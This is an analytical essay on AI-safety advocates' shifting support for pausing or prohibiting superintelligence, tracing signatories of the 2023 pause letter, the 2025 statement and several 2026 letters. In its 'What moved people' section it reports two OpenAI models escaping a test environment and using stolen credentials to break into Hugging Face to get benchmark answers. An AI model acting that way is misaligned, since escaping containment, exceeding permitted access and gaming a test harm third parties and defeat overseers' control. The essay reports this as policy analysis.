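These counts cover 29 chosen people, not the whole field. In the looser count, seven people with an entry for 2025 had not signed in 2023, and four of them (57%) signed the 2025 statement. Another seven with an entry for 2025 had signed in 2023, and only Musk (14%) did not sign again. On signatures alone, this looks like migration toward signing.

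Seven more people probably did not sign in 2023 and have no entry for 2025: Yudkowsky, LeCun, Ng, Gebru, Hassabis, Hendrycks and Shlegeris. The share of converts falls to 29% (4 in 14) if none of them signed the 2025 statement and rises to 79% (11 in 14) if all of them did. The low end is more plausible, because FLI counted no signers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, or among the leaders of Google DeepMind, and a signature from Ng would have made news.

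The way the panel was chosen also exaggerates migration. Sixteen members qualified by signing a text or objecting to one, so researchers who signed neither text and objected to neither were left out. If the factions are stable, there should be many such people.

The gaps among the 2023 signers matter less. Eight of the 15 have no entry for 2025, but that doesn't mean they retreated. One of them, Miotti, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and another, Campos, probably defended the 2025 statement against Ball.

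### Four people whose records changed

Mowshowitz is the only panel member documented as having refused to sign in 2023 and having signed in 2025. He thought the pause letter was "deeply flawed", though at first he was glad that it existed. He now says he was wrong to be glad. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed two months later, and for years people have used it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI by claiming that they must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he says is usually untrue.

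His opinion of the pause letter therefore got worse between the refusal and the signature, the opposite of what migration would predict. His fear of advanced AI doesn't seem to have changed, since he was happy to sign the extinction statement in May 2023, but the text he was asked to sign did. He places the 2025 statement between the two earlier ones, as more prescriptive than the extinction statement but "not a call to 'pause' at this time". It calls only for nobody to build what might plausibly be a superintelligence under anything like present conditions.

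Mowshowitz adds that the statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time. He points out that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, doesn't expect even AGI to arrive soon. This is a fair reply to Krishnan, but it is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence in two years and wants to build it, because the prohibition would affect that person almost at once.

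Mowshowitz still endorsed a halt by signing. He wants governments to forbid a class of AI development until developers make a strong case for it. It is unclear whether he would have signed the same sentence in March 2023, but nothing in his account suggests he would have refused.

Hinton was at Google when FLI published the pause letter, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement within weeks of leaving. Leaving freed him to criticize the industry, so his job is the most natural explanation for the timing.

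It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kenton and Kumar signed the pause letter while working for the same parent company. A signature from Hinton would have embarrassed Google far more than theirs did, so he may have felt more constrained. He may also have thought the letter was a bad idea, or become more worried during the spring. By 2025 he was willing to call for a prohibition, which goes well beyond making extinction risk a priority, but we can't tell from the signatures whether he would have supported one in 2023.

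Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI in 2023, and no OpenAI employee is known to have signed the pause letter. He had left the company by the time he signed the 2025 statement. He called the statement "basically common sense" and said much work remained to turn it into a policy. He did not say what he had thought of the pause letter.

His later work shows more clearly what he wants. In July 2026 he and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would do this by slowing research, forcing the labs to be more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. They don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

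If scientists agreed in 2033 that superintelligence was safe and the public approved, the 2025 statement's prohibition would end seven years before the date in the 2026 proposal. If scientists still disagreed in 2040, the prohibition would continue. Kokotajlo can support both without contradiction, since both would prevent a race now. But the 2026 proposal is closer to pacing than to FLI's prohibition, so his demands for a halt have not grown steadily stronger since he left OpenAI.

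Musk signed the pause letter but not the 2025 statement. The Daily Beast's launch-day report on the new signers made this unclear by repeating old warnings from Musk and Altman, though neither had signed the statement.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, written by a supporter of the statement, notes that Musk and Hassabis have both said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time. The writer sees little difference between these remarks and FLI's text and wants employees to press their leaders to sign. The writer is unsure how sincere the three men are, because they seldom raise the subject and, when they do, insist that coordination could never happen.

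Someone who says "I would slow down if I could" means they would slow down if everyone else did. The 2025 statement asks for everyone to slow down, so a lab head who meant the remark could have signed without slowing down alone. A lab head who thought coordination impossible might see no point in signing, though most of the people interviewed about the pause letter had little hope of a pause and signed to draw attention to the problem. Musk signed that letter, so doubt that the demand would succeed doesn't convincingly explain why he didn't sign in 2025.

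Elon Musk signed in 2023 but not in 2025, probably because his interests had changed. His AI company was brand new in March 2023, and by October 2025 it was competing to build superintelligence, so signing would have meant publicly opposing its goal. There is no sign that he had become less afraid of AI.

FLI worded its 2025 request differently, but of the four men, only Mowshowitz has confirmed that the new wording changed his decision. Hinton and Kokotajlo had also left their employers, and Musk had acquired a large stake in the race to develop AI. None of the four is known to have dropped an objection to halting AI development.

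The looser count adds Elmore as a fourth person who signed only in 2025. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, and nothing suggests that she opposed one in 2023.

### Where Yudkowsky stood in 2025

Yudkowsky's position in 2025 is much clearer than whether he signed the statement. He refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, and two and a half years later he was still arguing for much more than FLI was. MIRI (2025) said in its year-end fundraiser announcement that it spent the year on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on their public appearances and on talks with policymakers.

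It is unclear whether Yudkowsky signed the 2025 statement. He might have signed despite wanting a different text, as Soares did, or refused again for the reason he gave in 2023. Either way, his record would be misleading. Signing would make him look as if he had changed his mind, while refusing would group him with Altman, whose company depends on the large training runs that Yudkowsky wants to shut down everywhere.

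MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022, then turned to warning the public about the race to superintelligence. Most of this change in strategy came before either FLI text.

### Did the 2025 statement separate two camps?

Tegmark claimed that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates" Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely, from Camp B, which doesn't want anyone to race. If he is right, signers should belong to Camp B and non-signers to Camp A.

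All the signers on the panel whose reasons are known oppose racing to superintelligence under present conditions, including Bengio, who hopes that people will eventually build it safely. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone belongs to Camp B, or at least not to Camp A.

A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Altman and Amodei fit Tegmark's description of Camp A reasonably well. LeCun doesn't, because he thinks the current kind of model is a dead end, and Gebru doesn't, because she objects to treating superintelligence as the main issue. Yudkowsky would belong to Camp B whether he signed or not. Other counterexamples are the man at a top AI company who was afraid to sign and the commenter from California who objected only to the clause about public support.

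Tegmark also thought the camps differed on policy: Camp A tends to favor self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines, aircraft and restaurants. The signatures of lab staff don't fit this well. By FLI's count, at least 18 of the 33 lab employees who asked for binding limits in the red lines call did not sign the 2025 statement. Some may have been afraid to sign. Others probably wanted enforceable rules without a prohibition, a position that fits neither of Tegmark's camps.

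He said it would be "oversimplified" to predict someone's camp from whether an AI company funds them. Some lab employees signed the statement, which supports his point.

### The objection that labels harden groups

The commenter who worried that naming the camps would harden them agreed that Tegmark had identified a real disagreement, but thought the post's title made the problem worse by prompting readers to pick a side. Another commenter wanted more than a single label to describe people's opinions and warned that a bad label could have predictable bad effects.

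Others thought the division was useful. One argued that the phrase "AI safety community" had been hiding a conflict between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. Because the two groups would do very different things, this commenter thought pretending they were allies would help nobody. The commenter didn't consider members of Camp A immoral for their position, but thought someone had to tell them plainly that it would get everyone killed. The commenter admitted that persuading and sometimes shaming people departed from the habits of discussion that make a forum like LessWrong pleasant.

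Neither side had evidence about what the labels do. Both could plausibly be right. The labels may help legislators who had assumed that everyone in AI safety wanted the same thing, and also make it harder for an undecided researcher at a lab to sign. The second effect would make the panel look more stable, because people would hold back from signing to avoid joining a side.

### The people who back both strategies

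The proposed third group wants both efforts funded. Its critic called this position "fake", meaning that a funder deciding whom to support should assume that almost nobody who claims to hold it is sincere. He added that he could be wrong.

His opponent thought "fake" was the wrong word if the group had any sincere members, and compared the group to a composite picture of 20 people, 12 generated by AI and eight real. Nobody should call that a picture of fake people, they said. The critic replied that camps hire, fund and campaign more or less as units, so the insincere majority matters more than the exceptions.

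At least some people seem to hold this position. One commenter expected that humanity would neither stop AI nor control it, but supported both efforts anyway. Another, in a separate discussion, was spending most of their time on international coordination and planned to return to helping alignment research afterward. They thought humanity would probably get less of both than it needed, but should try its best on each.

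Signing the statement doesn't distinguish these people from Camp B, because both can sign it. One example on the panel is Bengio, who wants both a prohibition and more safety research. A lab employee who works on alignment research and signs the statement is also backing both strategies, whatever their employer is doing.

### Two plans instead of two camps

In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an alignment researcher argued that Tegmark should have sorted strategies instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. People choose between them based on how likely they think each is to work, but the plans are compatible. Someone working on Plan 2 could agree that Plan 1 would be safer but think it unrealistic.

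If that's true, working on Plan 2 is no reason to refuse to sign the 2025 statement. The researcher also argued that even people who have more hope in Plan 2 should give Plan 1 more support, because far more money already goes to Plan 2. The post gives no figures, and the funding argument isn't really needed to justify signing, which takes almost no money but can hurt a person's reputation and career.

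The researcher gives a less charitable explanation for why people still refuse. The researcher thinks some people at the labs want status and have persuaded themselves that their own company must get there first, and that sincere researchers who work alongside them absorb their reluctance to support a halt. The researcher feared that asking "which side are you on?" would push those sincere people closer to their colleagues.

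A commenter on the post, who was campaigning for international coordination, thought this underrated honest disagreement. They had spoken to people who understood the arguments for pessimism and were still not convinced, for reasons including these:

- It may be fairly easy to keep AI corrigible, which means willing to accept correction and shutdown, as long as developers don't push its abilities too far.
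- A sudden runaway in capabilities may be unlikely, in which case developers would get more than one chance to learn from mistakes.
- An AI that cared about humans only slightly might still leave them the solar system.
- A long pause might become unstable, and the institutions needed to enforce it might stifle useful innovation.
- Governments may not agree to a pause until somebody has built a system frightening enough to persuade them.

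The commenter was at most about 75% confident that any of these was wrong. A critic answered that anyone who claims expertise and thinks safe AGI is achievable has a duty to defend that view in public against strong technical objections. That's a reasonable standard, but as the commenter noted, people in the field disagree about which objections are strong.

The first two points are arguments about how hard alignment is. If they are correct, a prohibition is less necessary but not harmful. The last two are arguments that a halt could do damage, which makes them better reasons for not signing. The researcher had asked opponents to explain why stopping the race internationally would be worse than what happens by default, without comparing it to an ideal alternative in which the leading country spends its whole lead on safety. The point about instability comes closest to answering this, but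 the commenter didn't estimate how likely a pause was to fail or how much damage the failure would do.

One reply argued that the plans could work against each other. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to want their own side to go faster, so the success of Plan 1 would harm them. Altman and Amodei could be in this position if they believe their companies are safer than the alternatives. In that case, their refusals follow from Plan 2, and Tegmark's description of Camp A fits them better than the researcher's does.

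For most people on the panel, though, the two plans are a better description than Tegmark's camps. Bengio supports both plans, and judging by their work, Campos and Kokotajlo do too. Tegmark's camps are most useful for describing the heads of the labs, who have to choose whether to race.

### Stable factions or migration

The panel weakly supports the view that the factions were stable. Four of the seven probable non-signers of 2023 with a known 2025 record signed in 2025, which suggests movement between factions, but none of the four is known to have changed their mind about halting AI. Mowshowitz responded to a different text, Elmore runs a group that campaigns for a pause, and Hinton and Kokotajlo had left companies that a pause would have affected. Hinton and Kokotajlo may also have changed their views, particularly Hinton.

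The better test of migration is the three people on the panel whose reasons for refusing in 2023 applied equally to the 2025 statement. LeCun opposed limits on research, Ng thought government enforcement would set a bad precedent, and Gebru objected to the focus on futuristic dangers. A 2025 signature from any of them would be strong evidence of migration. None is known to have signed, but all three have blank entries for 2025, so this result holds only if reporters would have noticed a signature.

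Some people do convert, including Albert and Gigi Wenger, who described their change of mind in detail, but they are funders and not on the panel. The researcher who wrote about the two plans had spent about three and a half years on alignment research and was switching to Plan 1 because there wasn't enough time left. This person was already pessimistic about alignment and changed their work, much as MIRI did around 2022. Counting only signatures would miss this change, and counting it as migration would overstate how much the person's opinions had changed.

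The biggest gap in the panel is among ordinary lab staff. The case for migration would be much stronger if most of the ten unnamed signers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked there in 2023 and opposed a pause at the time, and weaker if they joined later or had agreed with the pause letter but kept quiet.

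## 2026: lab staff and safety groups sign calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government about slowing AI development. Nine months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had counted 15 signers of the 2025 statement at the three leading labs. The two groups asked for different things, as did the people who signed the year's other prominent calls, so these counts don't establish the migration that the panel failed to find.

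| Text | Date in 2026 | Who signed | What they asked for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 24 March | Organizations and the public | Many measures, including a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Prohibition |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July | Employees of AI companies | US support for building the tools to slow automated AI research | Means to slow down |
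| Team Human statement | Autumn | YouTube creators and the public | A global slowdown through international agreements | Slowdown |
| Containment letter | 13 October | About 400 scientists | International standards for containing AI that can carry out cyberattacks | None of these |

Only the declaration contains a halt position.

### What the signers of Pacing the Frontier wanted

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to coordinate a slowdown. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

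They did not say what the tools should be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted the letter, endorsed it and collected some suggestions. The policy researcher Tim Fist would begin with more monitoring capacity in government, more transparency from the labs and better enforcement of export controls on chips. MIRI has found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced bit for bit if a developer reports enough information, so an inspector might be able to rerun a declared computation to check that a lab did what it claimed.

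Mowshowitz thought the wording was masterful because it let people sign for different reasons. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, chose "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown", and left out the full extent of the danger. So a signature doesn't show whether the signer wants a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause".

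Seventy signers left public comments, which akrolsmir copied along with the names, and some of them wanted a slowdown or something stricter. David Clyde, who works on the early training of models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

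Other signers were much less enthusiastic. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said it may never be necessary. The Decoder concluded that signing did not mean agreeing, and cited Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing could do more harm than good but would rather see it planned than attempted in a panic.

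Two of the comments repeat objections that critics had made to the 2025 statement. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, as Dean Ball had. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems. An OpenAI employee had similarly feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. These had been reasons not to sign in 2025, but Drago and Houghton could sign in 2026 because they were asking for work on a mechanism that might avoid both problems.

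### Why 1,054 and 15 are not comparable

The three leading labs account for 1,054 of the names in akrolsmir's copy: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Another 62 signers worked at Meta, where FLI found no signers in 2025. The copy is unofficial, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same overall total.

The 1,054 signers are about 70 times the 15 that FLI counted, but from Google, FLI counted only DeepMind staff, while the 2026 list includes anyone who gave Google as their employer, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Without Google, the 2026 list has 863 signers and FLI's count has 10.

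The 2026 organizers also let people sign anonymously, and 267 did. Even if all 267 worked at the three labs, at least 787 people at those labs signed under their own names. Still, anonymity solved the problem of employees being afraid to sign, which Max Tegmark had tried to solve in 2025 by inviting them to sign once enough of their colleagues would.

Signing was also much safer for Anthropic and OpenAI employees in 2026, because both companies endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI employees who signed the 2025 statement were publicly asking for something Altman had declined to support.

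The mild request probably matters too, since the 2026 letter did not ask for a prohibition. But the red lines call of September 2025 would not have stopped any training run either, and 33 people at the three labs signed it. Something else must account for the difference between 33 and 1,054. Company endorsement, recruitment inside the labs and the events of the intervening ten months are all plausible explanations, but the list of signers alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

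Most employees did not sign, even with their employers' approval. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures on the evening of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google.

The Google figure is probably too high, because it seems to divide signatures from all of Google by the number of employees at DeepMind alone. The employee counts behind these shares also include sales staff and recruiters, who may never have heard of the letter before it came out. Mowshowitz noted that the share who signed was much higher among the best-known people.

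The list then grew slowly. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 names the day after its release, and the software developer Simon Willison later quoted 1,324. The Team Human campaign, whose website links to a news story from mid-September, still gave "more than 1,300". If that number was current, very few people signed in response to the public alarm of early September, but the campaign may have used an old figure.

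### Names that recur

FLI did not name the 15 lab employees in its 2025 count, so nobody can check how many of them also signed in 2026. The red lines call is easier to compare because its organizers published signers' names and employers. At least 18 of 22 lab employees who signed that call also signed Pacing the Frontier. The 22 are all the signers from Anthropic and OpenAI, plus seven from Google DeepMind. The 18 include all six from OpenAI, though one of them, Dan Mossing, now works at Anthropic. Others may have signed anonymously.

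Several of the signers had been signing such texts since 2023. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the red lines call and the 2026 letter, all while working for the same company or its parent. Amodei, Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith had signed the extinction statement. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, and his comment on the 2026 letter links to an essay he wrote in March about restraining AI development for the sake of safety. The list also includes a Michael Cohen at Anthropic, but the name is too common to tell whether he is the doctoral student who signed the pause letter.

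These people could sign in 2026 without changing their minds. Kenton, who signed the 2023 call for a six-month halt, wrote in 2026 that the "option to buy time" would help research on overseeing AI. That is a smaller request than the 2023 one, though nothing suggests that he had abandoned the larger one.

Ball, who now works at OpenAI, opposed the 2025 statement but said he was proud to have signed the 2026 letter. He does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be "negligent" not to have a plan. He also thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, a more hopeful view of coordination than he took in 2025. His two positions are still in tension, since whatever lets governments verify a slowdown would also help them enforce a ban.

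Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed. Six weeks later he resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". The signatures did not show how far his view differed from that of Hadfield, who thought there was no danger yet.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had signed both FLI texts, could not sign the letter because it was for lab employees, but he reviewed it clause by clause. He was heartened by the sentence about losing control and grateful for the work of getting companies to agree. He called "pace" a "weasel-word" and objected to the opening about a "dramatically better future", which he compared to engineers praising the commutes a bridge might allow while disagreeing about whether it would collapse. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's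 sentence but thought that many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. If he is right, many of the letter's 1,134 signatories would not have signed the 2025 statement.

### Safety groups and the public

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) repeated its call for a prohibition on superintelligence in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it dates 24 March 2026. The text on the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace makes one small change to the 2025 demand. The 2025 statement required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" before the prohibition is lifted, while the declaration uses "can be done". The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without agreeing that any particular company will follow it.

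The declaration also goes further than the 2025 statement in places. It calls for a ban on designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, and it sets no condition for lifting that ban. The ban resembles two examples that the red lines organizers gave but did not endorse.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows the logos of 42 endorsing organizations. The endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and several Christian groups. Those that work mainly on AI include FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, the Center for Humane Technology, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Evitable, a nonprofit that David Krueger founded.

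Almost all of these groups have leaders who favored a halt or signed the pause letter in 2023. Tristan Harris, Marc Rotenberg, Andrea Miotti and Krueger all signed the letter. The logos don't include MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, METR or Apollo Research. They may not be a complete list, and a group could support the prohibition but not sign a document that also covers children, jobs and democracy. But unions, churches and civic groups give the declaration its breadth, and few of them had a position on halting AI in 2023 that they could have abandoned.

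Public signatures on the declaration are weaker evidence of support for a prohibition than the organizations' endorsements. On Ekō's form, people sign if they agree that AI should adapt to humanity and that governments should hold powerful AI companies accountable. The short text above the form doesn't mention superintelligence, so someone could easily sign without reading the clause about a prohibition.

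Signers of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign recruited YouTube creators, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, and says they have more than 300 million subscribers in total. Its organizers propose tracking AI chips as governments track nuclear material and creating a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also say they join the signers of the 2025 statement in opposing smarter-than-human AI for now, but the sentence that people sign does not include this.

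The creators' reasons vary as much as the pause letter signers' reasons did. The maker of Joseph's Machines cited the AI models that escaped from a test and hacked a company in July. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation, though a slowdown would do little about misinformation from models that are already public.

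The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The center asked for no particular action in 2023 but is now collecting support for a slowdown. This makes it the clearest example of a safety organization moving toward a restriction, though a slowdown is not a prohibition. The center's leaders may have already wanted a slowdown in 2023 and kept the extinction statement short so that more people would sign.

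In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a narrower text calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), by the news agency Report. They thought developers should at first cut frontier models off from outside networks, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. These rules might slow a company down, but the signers' aim was to make testing safe. Bengio and Hinton had both signed the 2025 statement, and signing a milder text a year later doesn't mean they had retreated from it. Days before the call, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

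### What moved people

Before the employees' letter, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that the models had escaped a test environment by using a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. By OpenAI's account at the time, as Nolan reported it, the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

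This came about a week before the letter, but the signers' comments suggest that it was not their main reason for signing. Of the first 64 comments on the letter's site, only one, by Meta data engineer Walker Smith, mentions the attack. About a dozen mention AI taking over AI research. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he gives general instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, and it runs the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month.

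The people who left comments were a small, self-selected share of the signers, but their reasons are plausible, since they were describing changes in their own jobs and OpenAI must have started work on the wording some time before the letter appeared. The attack may have mattered more to people who were undecided. Mowshowitz says that before he knew about the attack, he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down. Afterward, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models' behavior.

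Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought the argument to a wider audience. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Hubinger had already signed the extinction statement, the red lines call and Pacing the Frontier, but he was now openly describing a risk that the July letter had left out.

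Amodei's account comes closest to describing a change of mind. In an essay on 12 September, he argued that the industry should improve AI capabilities more slowly when safeguards can't keep up. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he explained that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023 because models then could not work coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now considered the situation "totally different". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could reduce the risk substantially if developers used the time for safety work.

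This fills one of the gaps in the panel, since Amodei had no documented view of the pause letter. He opposed slowing down in 2023 and supported it in 2026. But his reason in 2023 was that the models were too weak, which no longer applies, so he could argue that his principles haven't changed. *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express reports him saying that pacing does not mean stopping. He also hasn't endorsed the prohibition that he declined to support in 2025.

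Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed toward the right path. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test new models before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if risks became severe (Business Standard).

| Panel member | Pause letter (2023) | 2025 statement | Position in 2026 |
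|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Opposed slowing down at the time | Did not sign | Signed Pacing the Frontier, then called for slower progress |
| Sam Altman | Declined | Did not sign | Supported pacing |
| Demis Hassabis | No record | No record | Proposed a standards body; praised Amodei's essay |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign | Supported Amodei's essay |
| Dean Ball | No record | Declined | Signed Pacing the Frontier |
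| Zachary Kenton | Signed | No record | Signed Pacing the Frontier |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Declined | Signed | Endorsed Pacing the Frontier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | No record | Signed | Grew more optimistic after Pacing the Frontier |
| Nate Soares | Signed | Signed | Welcomed Pacing the Frontier but wanted the word "stop" |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed the containment letter |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No record | Signed | Signed the containment letter |
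| David Krueger | Signed | No record | Called for an indefinite moratorium |

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Ball did not sign the 2025 statement but supported pacing in 2026. None is known to have endorsed a prohibition. Krueger signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and by September 2026 he wanted an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".

### Those who were not persuaded

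David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that labs can slow down without anyone's approval, and that asking the government to intervene amounts to asking for protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a handful of dominant Silicon Valley firms should write the safety rules for everyone.

Sacks is partly right, since OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after its security incidents without waiting for a treaty. But a company will pause alone only for as long as it can tolerate rivals catching up. A joint pause may be illegal, and Amodei argues that companies would need at least a waiver from competition law so that courts don't treat it as collusion. Gomez's worry is harder to answer, because OpenAI helped to word the letter and the largest labs would probably have the most influence over the tools.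 Critics can also point out that OpenAI's president was funding opposition to regulation while the company endorsed a request for more governance. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists the president, Greg Brockman, as a founder of a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favor AI regulation.

Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said a slowdown would not happen. Nvidia sells chips to most AI companies, so he has an interest in the question. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. At least some of his staff disagreed, since Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment, Summer Yue, had signed the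 July letter. Donald Trump called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", which is a serious obstacle for a letter addressed to his government.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. The commenter said the July signers were instead trying to change US policy, at a time when the US government was unwilling to give international bodies control over AI. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act.

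Yann LeCun is not known to have signed any of the four texts. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute his view that large language models are a dead end, because a model can break into a company without being close to superintelligent. His view remains a real objection to the main argument of Pacing the Frontier, since automating research on such models might only bring the industry to the dead end sooner. But it doesn't count against the containment letter, whose signers asked for protection against things that existing models had already done.

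People who take the danger seriously also continued to disagree. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) wrote in November that the "sophisticated and worldly position" in her circles was to be very concerned about overregulating AI. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She also doubts that a halt would keep people from restarting AI development for a very long time, which is one reason others give for opposing it. She compares people with this worry to someone on fire who won't let anyone put the fire out in case they can never get warm again.

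The subtitle of the 10 November issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* mentions AI safety advocates clashing over strategy. Later that month, Herd and cousin_it (2026) published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, a debate they had revised in private until both were satisfied. They convinced each other on many points and ended much closer together than they began. They also mention an essay by Scott Alexander, who had defended the 2025 statement against Ball, and a reply that accuses people of misrepresenting the case for unilateral pauses, in which one company stops without waiting for the others.
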